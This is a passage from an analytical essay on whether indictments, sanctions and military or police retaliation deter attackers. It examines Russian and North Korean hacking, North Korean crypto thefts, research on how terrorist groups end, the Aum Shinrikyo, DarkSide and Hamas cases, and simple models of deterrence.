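An indictment is a formal accusation that a court has yet to test. It allows American police to arrest the accused in the United States and gives prosecutors grounds to ask other countries to arrest and extradite him, but it does not authorize anyone to seize him in Russia or North Korea. Both governments deny the attacks, and neither has any reason to surrender people it allegedly ordered to carry them out.

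Sanctions restrict property and travel. The U.S. Department of the Treasury blocked any property of the listed people and organisations that came under American jurisdiction, and generally prohibited Americans from doing business with them. Listed people also cannot travel to the United States, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. The EU's sanctions freeze assets, ban travel and forbid Europeans from giving the targets money. Such sanctions could badly hurt a banker with a flat in London, but a salaried officer in Moscow who keeps his savings in Russia may hardly notice them, though he and his family lose the chance to live or travel in much of the world.

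Chosun Expo probably had more to lose than the officers did, because it sold programming to customers abroad and sanctions could drive them away. But it was a front company, and the North Korean government could presumably set up another under a different name.

By October 2020, six years after the United States began charging foreign governments' hackers, none of those charged had appeared in an American court, according to Just Security. The six Russians were still at large in April 2022, when the State Department announced its reward. Since then, American officials do not appear to have announced the arrest of any of them or of the three North Koreans. American officials believed Park was in North Korea when prosecutors charged him, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018). Prosecutors say North Korea has at times stationed the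 three men abroad, but in countries such as China and Russia, which are unlikely to extradite them.

Charges can still matter years later if a suspect travels to a country that will arrest him. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese man, when he arrived in Milan in July 2025. American prosecutors accuse him of hacking for China's Ministry of State Security. Some officers also have to travel for their work. In 2018 four GRU officers went to the Netherlands to intercept Wi-Fi traffic at the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and Dutch intelligence caught them. Officers are harder to send on such missions once their names and photographs are on an FBI poster.

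Prosecutors had more success with North Korea's helpers than with its hackers. Ghaleb Alaumary, a Canadian-American who organised crews to launder money from North Korean bank thefts, agreed to plead guilty to a charge that carries up to 20 years in prison. The FBI also obtained warrants to seize about $1.9 million in cryptocurrency, part of the $11.8 million that the hackers stole from a New York financial firm. American investigators could reach him and the cryptocurrency because he lived in Ontario and it was held in accounts at two exchanges.

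### What the GRU unit did next

Unit 74455 kept operating after the Treasury's sanctions. A month later, in April 2018, it sent deceptive emails to British and international investigators who were studying the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, according to the American indictment. It also targeted a Georgian media company that year. In 2019 it tried to break into the Georgian parliament's network and, in October, defaced a wide range of Georgian websites. Just Security wrote that the attacks on Georgia had no apparent aim except to cause chaos.

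The unit also carried on after countries had publicly named it. In February 2020, Britain and the United States blamed it for the attacks on Georgia. In October, Britain announced that the GRU had also targeted the Tokyo Olympics. The UK Foreign Office's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* put the probability that Unit 74455 was responsible at over 95%.

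The indictment also did not end the unit's destructive work. In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Ukrainian officials and the security firm ESET reported that they had stopped the unit from cutting off electricity in part of the country. The security firm Mandiant later concluded that the unit had caused a power cut that October, while Russian missiles were hitting Ukrainian infrastructure. One of the six indicted officers had allegedly helped to write malware used in the unit's earlier blackouts, but it is unclear from the 2022 attacks whether any of the six were still involved.

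Some signs suggest that the unit cared about being caught. When it attacked the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea on February 9, 2018, it planted clues that pointed to North Korea's hackers. It would have had less reason to do this if it had expected no consequences. But the false clues may have had other purposes, such as wasting investigators' time or causing trouble between the two Koreas. American officials saw through them within two weeks.

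The unit's later operations were also more contained than NotPetya. None of those that American prosecutors listed between 2018 and 2019 spread uncontrollably around the world. The international response may not be the reason, because NotPetya's spread may have been an error. The Cipher Brief thought the GRU had expected the malware to stay in Ukraine, because it attacked through accounting software that was widely used there. If so, the unit had good reason to be more careful next time, whether or not anyone punished it. One reason would have been the damage to Russian companies, which UK Foreign Office officials said NotPetya had also hit.

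### North Korea's thefts

The charges against Park had even less visible effect. In October 2018, a month after they became public, hackers from the same alleged conspiracy stole $6.1 million from a Pakistani bank through cash machines. They robbed a Maltese bank the following February, and the New York firm in August 2020. Prosecutors did not prevent these thefts, though they later included them in the wider indictment.

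Cryptocurrency became North Korea's main target. Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році* (2026) gives yearly estimates of the amount stolen, with those up to 2025 coming from the research firm Chainalysis. The estimates rise from $29 million in 2017 to $522 million in 2018, stay at several hundred million for some years, and reach $1.65 billion in 2022. They fall to $661 million in 2023, then rise to $1.3 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. Most of the 2025 total came from the theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February, which the FBI blamed on a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor.

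On October 29, 2026, the same group allegedly broke into Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and stole $6.36 billion, more than four times as much as in the earlier theft. It took most of the money in about twenty minutes. The amount equals 22% of North Korea's economic output in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026). TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026) puts the country's thefts at $7.4 billion for the year and $12.8 billion since 2017, across 100 incidents. TRM, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, also estimates that North Korea's share of cryptocurrency stolen worldwide rose from 7% in 2020 to 85% in 2026.

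The Binance theft accounts for most of the increase in 2026. Without it, TRM Labs' total for the year would be about $1 billion, roughly half the Chainalysis figure for 2025. The comparison is rough because the two firms count differently, but it suggests that North Korea's hacking income depends heavily on a few large thefts. According to TRM Labs, five thefts account for $9.1 billion of everything North Korea has stolen since 2017.

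It is also unclear how many of the people behind WannaCry took part in the later thefts. Security firms have long used the name Lazarus Group for North Korean hackers, and some describe TraderTraitor as a specialised unit within or alongside it. Experts told The Straits Times that TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members (*North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*, 2026). The thefts are therefore better evidence of whether the measures deterred the North Korean state than of whether they deterred Park and his colleagues.

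The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the Binance theft within two days, compared with seven months for WannaCry in 2017. It published the addresses that held the stolen funds and asked exchanges and other companies to block transactions with them (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Issuers of stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money, worked with the security council of one blockchain network to freeze nearly $2.7 billion, more than a thousand times as much as the FBI seized in the 2021 case.

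Freezing the money cut North Korea's profit but did not punish it, and only some of the money could be frozen. TRM Labs found that the hackers still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer controls. The FBI said they were converting most of what they had stolen into Ethereum, which is one such asset, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft* (2026). Later estimates of the frozen sum are slightly higher but still leave North Korea with more than $3 billion unfrozen.

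The initial political response was mild. On the day the FBI made its accusation, President Trump said the United States did not yet know whether North Korea was responsible, and that "if it is, we'll talk to them about it". North Korea denied the accusation. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of its leader, Kim Jong Un, called it absurd and a political provocation, according to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto* (2026).

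North Korea may also have become harder to punish. The Straits Times reports that TraderTraitor's revenue could be paying for nearly half of the country's banned weapons programmes. Its claim that cryptocurrency dwarfs North Korea's income from China and Russia is doubtful. The Korea Times cites an estimate that North Korea has earned $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, well above TRM's figure for all its cryptocurrency thefts since 2017. Either way, North Korea has large sources of money that American sanctions have failed to cut off. Adam Farrar, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, thinks that this money and better relations with Moscow and Beijing give Kim less reason to compromise over his nuclear weapons.

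### What might have happened without the measures

Russia and North Korea both continued their attacks despite the charges and sanctions. We can't tell whether they would have done more without these penalties, because there is no otherwise identical state that went unpunished to compare them with, and an attack that an officer proposed and his superiors rejected would leave no public trace.

Other events also make it hard to isolate the effect of these measures. The March 2018 sanctions were a response to election interference as well as NotPetya, and the West was already punishing Russia for seizing Crimea. From 2022, Russia's major war in Ukraine gave the GRU a reason to attack power stations that outweighed the threat of indictment. North Korea's thefts grew while the cryptocurrency industry was becoming much larger, so its hackers had more to steal. Rising prices would have increased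 the dollar value of the thefts even if the number of coins stolen had stayed the same.

Sanctions over North Korea's nuclear weapons might even have encouraged some of the thefts. They have cut the country off from the global financial system, so it badly needs foreign currency, and stealing cryptocurrency is one of the few ways to get a lot of it quickly. The sanctions on Park and Chosun Expo were probably too narrow to have this effect, but the much broader nuclear sanctions illustrate why more punishment does not necessarily lead to fewer attacks.

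The best evidence that charges can influence a government comes from China, although that evidence is weak. The United States indicted Chinese military hackers in 2014, its first such case. A year later Xi Jinping promised Barack Obama that China would stop stealing commercial secrets by hacking. The Cipher Brief reported signs that the thefts declined a little after this kind of public shaming, but warned that some had become harder to detect. By October 2020, American prosecutors had charged Chinese state hackers with economic espionage twice that year.

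### Are the indictments worth bringing?

Just Security calls the policy of indicting state hackers a failure. The charges against the six GRU officers were the thirteenth set since 2014 and the third against members of the GRU. One of the officers, Anatoliy Kovalev, was already under indictment and Treasury sanctions for his alleged part in interfering with the 2016 American election. If prosecutors are right, though, he worked on the attack on the Winter Olympics before he was first charged and on the attack on the Georgian media company around the same time, so his case doesn't clearly show that the first indictment failed to deter him. American intelligence agencies also said Russia was trying to interfere again in the 2020 election, which is stronger evidence that earlier indictments had not deterred it.

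*The Latest GRU Indictment* adds that officers may fear their employer more than an American court. It also argues that repeated charges with few consequences could embolden governments, because each case is more evidence that they can safely ignore the next.

In *Indicting Russia's Most Destructive Cyberwar Unit*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Baram agrees that the indictment was unlikely to change Russia's behaviour. She defends it mainly because she thinks that publicly describing what Russia did to victims from France to South Korea helps to establish which behaviour other countries consider unacceptable. She thinks it also assures America's allies that the United States will eventually hold attackers to account. Governments can also reveal a good deal about an attack without naming the state they blame, as Singapore's did after hackers stole data from the country's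 main health provider in 2018.

The argument about norms is difficult to test. Russia and North Korea have not accepted the norms, and Baram offers no example of another government that held back because of them. There is better evidence that allies work together. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand coordinated their statements on NotPetya, and the EU later joined in with sanctions. American prosecutors thanked Ukraine, South Korea, New Zealand, Georgia and Britain, as well as Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter, for their help with the 2020 case. Even Just Security considers this cooperation the most promising part of the case.

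The sharpest disagreement is over how much an indictment reveals. Baram sees the detail as an advantage because it shows Russia that the United States can get inside its networks and map them, but Just Security objects that the GRU can use it to learn what to fix. For example, an investigator at the research group Bellingcat worked out that the FBI had almost certainly found the officers' photographs with a Russian face-recognition website. The GRU could then remove its officers' pictures from such sites, and American intelligence would lose a useful way of identifying them. The objection is strongest when prosecutors have little hope of an arrest, because they are then giving up secrets for a case that is unlikely to reach trial.

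Just Security recommends that prosecutors concentrate on criminals without a state to protect them, and leave government hackers to diplomats, intelligence agencies, the military and the Treasury. It also recommends disrupting attackers' equipment, which can be done without arresting anyone. In 2020 the American military's Cyber Command and Microsoft separately attacked Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers run by Russian criminals, and Microsoft used a court order to take down parts of it. Cyber Command had also disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread propaganda online, during the 2018 American elections.

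Secret operations of this kind may have harmed Russia and North Korea more than the public measures did. Baram presumes that Cyber Command conveys America's resolve behind the scenes, but she gives no details. Cyber Command has not said that it retaliated for NotPetya or WannaCry. If it did, the later attacks suggest that the damage did not stop either state for long.

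## How often are groups destroyed after a damaging attack?

Governments destroy only a minority of the groups that attack them. In a RAND study of 648 terrorist groups, police and soldiers had ended about one in five by 2006. Most of those groups never did anything as damaging as September 11 or NotPetya, so the figure doesn't show how often a very damaging attack leads to the attacker's destruction. But it is a better starting point than two famous cases with opposite results. Al-Qaeda lost its base and much of its strength, while the Russian and North Korean hackers lost little.

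### How terrorist groups end

In *How Terrorist Groups End*, Jones and Libicki (2008) examined terrorist groups active at some point between 1968 and 2006. They defined terrorism as politically motivated violence against noncombatants, meant to frighten an audience. They left out governments, so their results do not apply to states such as Russia or North Korea. They counted a group as ended when it ceased to exist or gave up terrorism.

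By 2006, 244 of the 648 groups were still active. Another 136 had splintered, with their members joining other terrorist groups or starting new ones. Jones and Libicki set these aside because the terrorism continued under other names. For each of the remaining 268 groups, they chose the main reason it ended. Joining the political process accounted for 43%, arrests or killings by police and intelligence agencies for 40%, the group's victory for 10% and military force for 7%.

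Police and soldiers therefore ended 47% of the 268 groups, or roughly 126. That is a fifth of all the groups in the study, although governments may have since defeated some that were still active.

Choosing a single main reason for each group's end probably hides some of the effect of retaliation. Jones and Libicki point out that police pressure can make terrorism so dangerous and unproductive that a group turns to politics, even if the police never catch its leaders. Hans-Joachim Klein, a West German who helped to seize oil ministers in Vienna in 1975, later wrote that he left the underground partly because he was tired of running and hiding. Sympathisers can also turn against a group because of what it has done.

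Policing worked best against small groups and almost never worked against groups with more than 1,000 members. For example, the United Freedom Front, a small group, claimed about ten bombings around New York in the early 1980s, and the authorities had arrested all seven of its known members by the end of 1985.

Armies, by contrast, often had little to attack, because nearly two-thirds of the groups had fewer than 100 members. Military force was more effective against groups strong enough to wage an insurgency, and ended 25% of those. In 2000, for instance, Britain sent about 4,500 soldiers and an aircraft carrier to Sierra Leone and helped to rout the Revolutionary United Front.

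Religious groups were particularly hard to eliminate. Counting those that splintered, only 32% of them had ended, compared with 62% of all groups. None of the 45 that ended had won. Twenty-six splintered, police eliminated 13, military force eliminated three, and three turned to politics.

Jones and Libicki concluded that the United States should rely mainly on police and intelligence work against al-Qaeda. Their averages are a weak argument against the invasion of Afghanistan, though, because al-Qaeda, unlike a group of 50 people in a European city, had camps and a host government that an army could overthrow. The averages support their advice better for the years after 2001, when al-Qaeda's members had scattered and police in Pakistan were arresting hundreds of them.

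### Killing or capturing leaders

Governments often respond to an attack by killing or arresting the leaders of the group responsible. Researchers call this decapitation, and they disagree about how well it works.

Jenna Jordan, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, is the best-known sceptic of decapitation, the removal of a group's leader. Her 2009 article *When Heads Roll* examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004, according to News Anarchist (2026). Most of the groups survived for more than two years after losing a leader, and she concluded that decapitation could even prolong the life of groups that would otherwise have dissolved.

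Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, reached the opposite conclusion from a sample of 207 groups active between 1970 and 2008. The sample generally included only groups that had carried out at least four attacks, one of them fatal. He found 204 cases in which a government had killed or captured a group's top leader. He objected that using a two-year deadline means expecting a "silver bullet", and compared this to rejecting chemotherapy because of its short-term side effects.

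Price used a survival model, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients live with and without a treatment. In his model, the risk that group *i* will end at age *t*, if it has lasted that long, is

hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β′x)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk at that age, x is a list of the group's characteristics, including whether it has lost its leader, and β is a list of weights estimated from the data. Each characteristic multiplies the baseline risk, so a multiplier of 2 for losing a leader would double the risk.

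Price estimated that losing a leader multiplied a group's risk of ending by between 3.6 and 6.7, depending on whether he assumed the effect lasted one year, two years or indefinitely. Whether the government killed or captured the leader made no clear difference. Losing its leader in its first year made a group almost nine times as likely to end. The effect was about half as large for groups that were ten years old and might have vanished for those that were twenty.

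Of the 131 groups that lost a leader, 93 (71%) had ended by 2008, compared with 44 (58%) of the 76 that did not. This gap is much smaller than the multipliers suggest, partly because the multipliers measure a group's risk of ending at a given age and adjust for other differences between the groups, such as the wealth of the country they were fighting. The multipliers are therefore reliable only if those adjustments are sound.

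A government may also find it easier to catch the leader of a group that is already collapsing, in which case the capture did not cause the collapse. *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston 2012) addresses this by comparing failed attempts to remove leaders with successful ones. Whether an attempt succeeds often depends on luck. In 1916, for example, American agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill. If luck decides which leaders survive, the groups whose leaders narrowly escaped show what would have happened to the other groups if their leaders had not been removed.

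Johnston found 118 attempts to remove guerrilla leaders in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Forty-six of the attempts succeeded. The successes and failures looked similar in most respects, including how rich and democratic the government was, but the governments that succeeded tended to rule larger populations. In years when a government removed a leader, the war was 27 percentage points more likely to end than in years when an attempt failed, and the government was 32 percentage points more likely to win.

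Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, praised both studies but was not persuaded. She pointed out that about 30% of the groups that lost a leader in Price's data ended within two years. If a group collapsed ten years after losing its leader, she argued, something else might have caused it. She also objected that Johnston studied guerrillas, who need not attack civilians, and that his study left out the many strikes after 2003 that failed to destroy or seriously weaken their targets.

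She also objected that Johnston should have looked at groups that had not lost a leader at all. He had partly done so in a separate test, which compared successful and failed attempts with similar years in which the government made no attempt. Successful attempts still raised the chance of a government victory by about 29 percentage points, while failed ones had no clear effect. He acknowledged that this comparison was more speculative, because governments choose when to attack and he could match the years only on things he could observe.

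The results conflict less than the conclusions do, because a group that loses its leader can become several times as likely to end and still be more likely than not to survive the next two years. Jordan and Price also agree that removing leaders has little effect on groups more than twenty years old. Jordan's *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* explains why some groups withstand such losses. Older and larger groups tend to develop a bureaucracy, which makes it easier to replace a leader, and support from the surrounding community also helps a group recover.

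None of these studies measures the effect of one unusually damaging attack. Jones and Libicki recorded how groups ended but did not compare how they fared before and after their worst attacks. Price applied the same main requirement to groups that had killed one person and groups that had killed thousands. A better test might use Johnston's method to compare groups whose bombs went off with groups whose bombs failed by chance. If the groups whose bombs went off fared worse afterwards, the damage would probably be the reason. Without such a test, we have to rely on individual cases. The next three differ in what protected the attacker.

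### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the end of the world was near. In June 1994, its members released sarin, a nerve gas, in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was gravely injured in the attack, and Aum went unpunished for nine months.

By March 1995 the police were preparing to raid Aum's premises over the kidnapping of a man whose sister had fled the movement. Aum learned of the plan, and on March 20 its members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, apparently to divert the police. The attack killed at least 13 people and injured thousands.

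The raids began two days later. Police searched Aum's main compound near Mount Fuji and found large stocks of the chemicals needed to make sarin. Followers later tried to release cyanide gas in Tokyo's busiest station, but the device failed. Police arrested Asahara at the compound on May 16, less than two months after the attack. In October a court ordered Aum dissolved as a religious corporation, which took away its legal status and tax privileges. Japan hanged Asahara and twelve of his followers in July 2018.

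Price reports that Aum's membership fell by more than 90% during the 1990s. The remaining followers renamed the movement Aleph in 2000, and some later left to form Hikari no Wa. The successor groups have had well over a thousand members between them and have not carried out another attack like the one on the subway. The Japanese government has kept them under surveillance.

Aum had almost no protection once the police knew whom to blame, because its leaders, laboratories and money were in a rich country with a capable police force, and no foreign government sheltered them. But the subway attack did not cause all of Aum's losses, and it may have caused less of them than the group's collapse suggests. Police were about to search the compound anyway and would probably have found the chemicals. The attack did make the response far larger, and the men responsible were executed.

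### DarkSide

DarkSide was a criminal business that leased ransomware to other hackers, called affiliates, and took a share of the ransoms. On May 7, 2021, an affiliate's attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a pipeline that carries almost half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Drivers queued for petrol, and some stations ran out. The company paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, and restarted the pipeline on May 12.

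DarkSide seems not to have wanted this much attention. Three days after the shutdown, it announced that its goal was to make money and that it would check its affiliates' targets in future. About a week after the attack, it told affiliates that it had lost access to its servers and that someone had emptied its payment account, and said it was closing because of American pressure. No government claimed to have seized the servers, and security researchers suspected that DarkSide might have invented the story to keep its affiliates' money.

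On June 7 the Justice Department announced that it had seized 63.7 bitcoin, or 85% of the coins Colonial had paid in ransom. The seized coins were worth only about $2.3 million by then, because the price of bitcoin had fallen.

DarkSide's members kept working after it closed. A ransomware group called BlackMatter appeared in July with very similar code. In November it announced that it was closing too, again citing pressure from the authorities, and a third group, ALPHV or BlackCat, appeared at about the same time. The FBI later said that many of BlackCat's developers and money launderers had links to DarkSide and BlackMatter. In February 2024 a BlackCat affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims. Change Healthcare's owner paid a ransom of $22 million, five times what Colonial had paid.

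If the loss of the servers was retaliation, the response to DarkSide took about a week. That was faster than the American air strikes after September 11 but slower than the police raids on Aum. It also did less harm to the people involved than either of those responses. DarkSide's members lost their name, some equipment and part of one ransom, but they kept their skills, their contacts and, in most cases, their freedom. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of another ransomware gang, and an American official said that one of them was responsible for the Colonial attack. Such cooperation was rare, and it largely ended when Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

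Jones and Libicki would probably have classed DarkSide's end as splintering if it had been a terrorist group. The response would look like a success only if we counted group closures rather than later attacks by the same people.

### Hamas

Hamas had far more to defend than the other two groups. It had governed the Gaza Strip since 2007 and had tens of thousands of fighters, an extensive tunnel network and leaders in several foreign countries. On October 7, 2023, Hamas and its allies attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

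Israel began air strikes on Gaza the same day and launched a ground invasion less than three weeks later. Over the next two years it killed most of Hamas's senior leaders:

| Leader | Position | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Saleh al-Arouri | Deputy political leader | January 2024, Beirut |
| Mohammed Deif | Military commander | July 2024, Gaza |
| Ismail Haniyeh | Political leader | July 2024, Tehran |
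| Yahya Sinwar | Leader in Gaza, then of all Hamas | October 2024, Gaza |
| Mohammed Sinwar | Military commander in Gaza | May 2025, Gaza |

Sheltering abroad only partly protected Hamas's leaders. Israel killed two of them in foreign capitals, but its September 2025 strike on the group's negotiators in Qatar failed to kill the most senior men.

Hamas also lost thousands of fighters, but in January 2025 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that it had recruited almost as many militants as it had lost. The recruits were presumably less experienced than the fighters they replaced, so Hamas had recovered less than the numbers suggest.

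When a ceasefire began in October 2025, Israeli forces held slightly more than half of Gaza's territory. Within days, Hamas's police and gunmen reappeared in the rest and fought rival clans for control. In November the UN Security Council endorsed an American plan for an international force and Gaza's demilitarisation, but Hamas rejected it. At the end of 2025 Hamas was still armed and controlled the area where most of Gaza's people lived.

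Those people suffered far more from the response than Hamas's surviving leaders did. By the time of the ceasefire, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinians killed, without separating fighters from civilians.

Hamas's survival fits the research on removing leaders fairly well. Hamas was 35 years old when it attacked, well past the age at which Price and Jordan find that removing leaders has much effect. It also had the bureaucracy, and at least some of the community support, that Jordan associates with resilience. But the research covers only the loss of leaders, while Israel also destroyed much of the territory that Hamas governed. Hamas kept fighting after losses far greater than a small group could have survived, though it was much weaker than before the attack.

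### The attacks and attackers missing from the data

These cases are easy to study because the attacks were notorious and the attackers became known, but many attackers stay anonymous. According to Price, the Global Terrorism Database attributes 36% of its attacks to "unknown groups". Researchers don't know what these groups lost, but unidentified attackers are hard to retaliate against, so leaving them out makes retaliation look more common than it is.

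People also forget attacks that did little harm to the attacker. If the subway attack had never happened, few people outside Japan would have heard of the gassing in Matsumoto. Someone looking for examples of attacks and their consequences would be much more likely to find the subway attack, which led to raids, trials and executions.

Some of the omissions have the opposite effect. Price included only groups with at least four attacks, which excluded trivial ones, such as a German group whose only recorded attack was throwing bags of paint at a ministry. But this rule could also exclude a group that carried out one serious attack and then lost all its members to the police, so his data might be missing the quickest and most complete retaliation. Johnston started his study in 1975 because he thought earlier news reports would have missed too many failed attempts on leaders.

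Groups that never attacked because they feared the response are the hardest to count. Jones and Libicki quote the political scientist Martha Crenshaw as observing that some revolutionaries see a strong government as a reason not to use terrorism. They might have abandoned a plot or never started one, and a database of attacks would include neither.

The groups with the most to fear from retaliation had the most reason not to attack, so the groups that did attack probably include an unusual number that were well protected, had little to lose or misjudged their enemy. If most of them survived, that could mean that retaliation is weak, or that it is strong enough to deter most of the groups it would have destroyed.

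## What decides whether retaliation outweighs the gain?

An attacker benefits from an attack if it gains more than it can expect to lose. The expected loss is large only when the victims can identify the attacker, choose to respond and have some way to hurt it, and when the attacker has something it would have kept if it had not attacked. If any of these conditions fails, the attacker can lose little even after a very damaging attack.

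### A simple model

Suppose the attacker's stake is worth V. To take it away, the victims must identify the attacker (probability a), choose to act once they know (probability w), and reach what the attacker depends on if they act (probability r). The chance that retaliation destroys the stake is therefore a × w × r.

Some attackers would have lost their stake even if they had done nothing, perhaps because the police were about to arrest them. Call the chance of this s. Retaliation costs the attacker something extra only in the remaining 1 − s of cases, so

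Expected loss = a × w × r × (1 − s) × V

The attacker comes out ahead if the gain, G, is greater than this loss. In the four examples below, G is 10 and V is 100. The numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | a | w | r | s | Expected loss | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong victims, secure attacker | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 72.9 | No |
| Attacker mostly out of reach | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 8.1 | Yes |
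| Attacker likely to lose its stake anyway | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.29 | Yes |
| Every step is a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 12.5 | No |

Because the terms multiply, a high value for one does little to make up for a low value for another. If the attacker is mostly out of reach, perfect attribution raises its expected loss only from 8.1 to 9, which is still less than the gain. But a large enough stake can deter an attacker even when retaliation is unlikely. In the last row, the victims have only a one in eight chance of destroying the stake, and the attack still isn't worth it.

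For al-Qaeda, a, w and r were all high, and it had a safe haven that it would otherwise probably have kept for years. American officials named the GRU unit with confidence, but r was close to zero for officers who stayed in Russia. North Korea was also hard to reach, and it was already under so many sanctions that new ones could add little. For Aum, a, w and r were close to 1, but s was also high because the police were already preparing to raid it.

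These placements show which term made the difference in each case. They are not evidence that the model can predict anything, because it is easy to choose values that fit a known result.

The model also assumes that whoever orders the attack bears the loss, but the Taliban lost their government over an attack that al-Qaeda planned. The political scientists Kydd and Walter remark in *The Strategies of Terrorism* that the Taliban should have insisted on delaying September 11 until they had beaten the Northern Alliance. Bin Laden had to consider the Taliban's losses only to the extent that he cared about the Taliban or depended on them.

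### How the size of the attack matters

A bigger attack usually brings a bigger gain, but it also makes the victims more willing to respond. Suppose a small attack gains 2 and leaves w at 0.02. With the other values from the first row of the table, the expected loss is 1.62, which is less than the gain. An attack ten times as large might gain 20 but raise w to 0.9. The expected loss is then 72.9, which is much more than the gain. Al-Qaeda similarly escaped serious retaliation for bombing the USS Cole but not for September 11.

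An even larger attack could again gain the attacker more than it loses if it left the victims unable to respond. If the attack cut r to 0.1, the expected loss would fall to 8.1, while the gain might be far more than 20. Retaliation may therefore deter medium-sized attacks better than very small or overwhelming ones. An attacker that tries to disarm its victims and fails is in the worst position, because the victims are furious and still able to retaliate.

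In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon uses two gunslingers to illustrate the appeal of a disarming attack. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, with no risk of retaliation, but prefers peace to a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because the one who is shot would be dead and unable to punish the other for breaking the peace.

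He then applies the idea to two states, A and B, dividing a prize worth 1. Let A's chance of winning a war be p₁ if it strikes first and p₂ if it strikes second, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' losses from fighting. A will accept a share x only if x is more than p₁ − c_A, which is what it could expect from attacking. B will let A have that share only if x is less than p₂ + c_B.

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, and each would lose 0.15 in a war, whoever wins. If A's chance of winning is 60% when it strikes first and 40% when B does, both sides will accept any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55. If the chances are 80% and 20%, A demands at least 0.65 but B will concede at most 0.35, so no peaceful division is stable.

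Fearon doubts that this extreme case has caused many wars. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantages of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Fearon thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. The advantages of striking first mattered even less in the attacks described so far, because none of the attackers could have disarmed its main victims. The September 11 attacks damaged the Pentagon, but the United States began bombing Afghanistan within a month.

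### Misjudging the victims

An attacker decides using its own guess about w, which can be badly wrong. With the other values from the first row, an attacker that thinks w is 0.1 when it is really 0.9 expects to lose 8.1 but stands to lose 72.9.

The number of people killed in an attack is a poor guide to a government's resolve to fight back. Kydd and Walter argue that a government's response depends on how much it cares about the issue, how free it is to retaliate, and how much pain it can tolerate. After a suicide bomber killed 241 people at the US Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983, the United States withdrew from Lebanon. Kydd and Walter explain that it had only a marginal interest in the country. The United States could go home in the cases that bin Laden took as proof of its weakness, but it could not respond that way after September 11, when its own cities were the target.

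Kydd and Walter suspect he also misjudged American reach, though they admit this is hard to prove. Afghanistan is landlocked, the Soviet Union had failed to subdue it, and few would have predicted how quickly the Northern Alliance could advance with American help.

Victims cannot always correct such mistakes by announcing that they will fight, because a government that has no intention of fighting can easily make the same threat and has reason to do so. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Tsar's government refused, largely because it thought Japan would not dare to attack. According to Fearon, Japan had better information about both sides' forces but could not use it to change Russian minds. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims, and a detailed explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped them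 prepare.

Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) note that the parties to an international crisis often do not know each other's red lines. They cite research suggesting that a state escalates a crisis only after accounting for its opponent's visible strengths. If so, it is more likely to be surprised by strengths it cannot see, including the opponent's resolve.

Attackers may also expect an attack to frighten people and find that it angers them instead. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang try to explain why harm that should make people back down so often makes them resist or retaliate. An attacker who assumes that more harm always reduces resistance will underestimate w most when its attack is most damaging.

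### When the victims are unsure who attacked

Uncertain attribution lowers a. If the victims are half as likely to identify the attacker, the attacker's expected loss halves. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, show that each attacker's risk also depends on how other attackers behave.

The model has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets a chance to attack. The defender sees evidence that may be misleading and decides whom to punish, if anyone. Punishing the culprit benefits the defender, but punishing an innocent party harms it. If that benefit is a quarter of the loss from a mistake, the defender retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure.

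A potential attacker compares its gain with how much attacking would raise its chance of punishment. It attacks if

gain > sum over e of [P(e | attack) − P(e | no attack)] × R(e)

Here e is a possible piece of evidence, P is the probability that the defender sees it, and R(e) is the chance that the defender then punishes this attacker. The gain is measured relative to the harm from punishment. The subtraction matters because a party that might be punished for an attack that never happened has less reason to hold back. Subtracting has a similar effect to 1 − s in the simpler model.

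The defender can make several kinds of mistake:

- It can miss an attack. Iran spent more than a year blaming faulty parts, poor engineering or sabotage by its own people for centrifuge failures that a computer worm called Stuxnet had caused.
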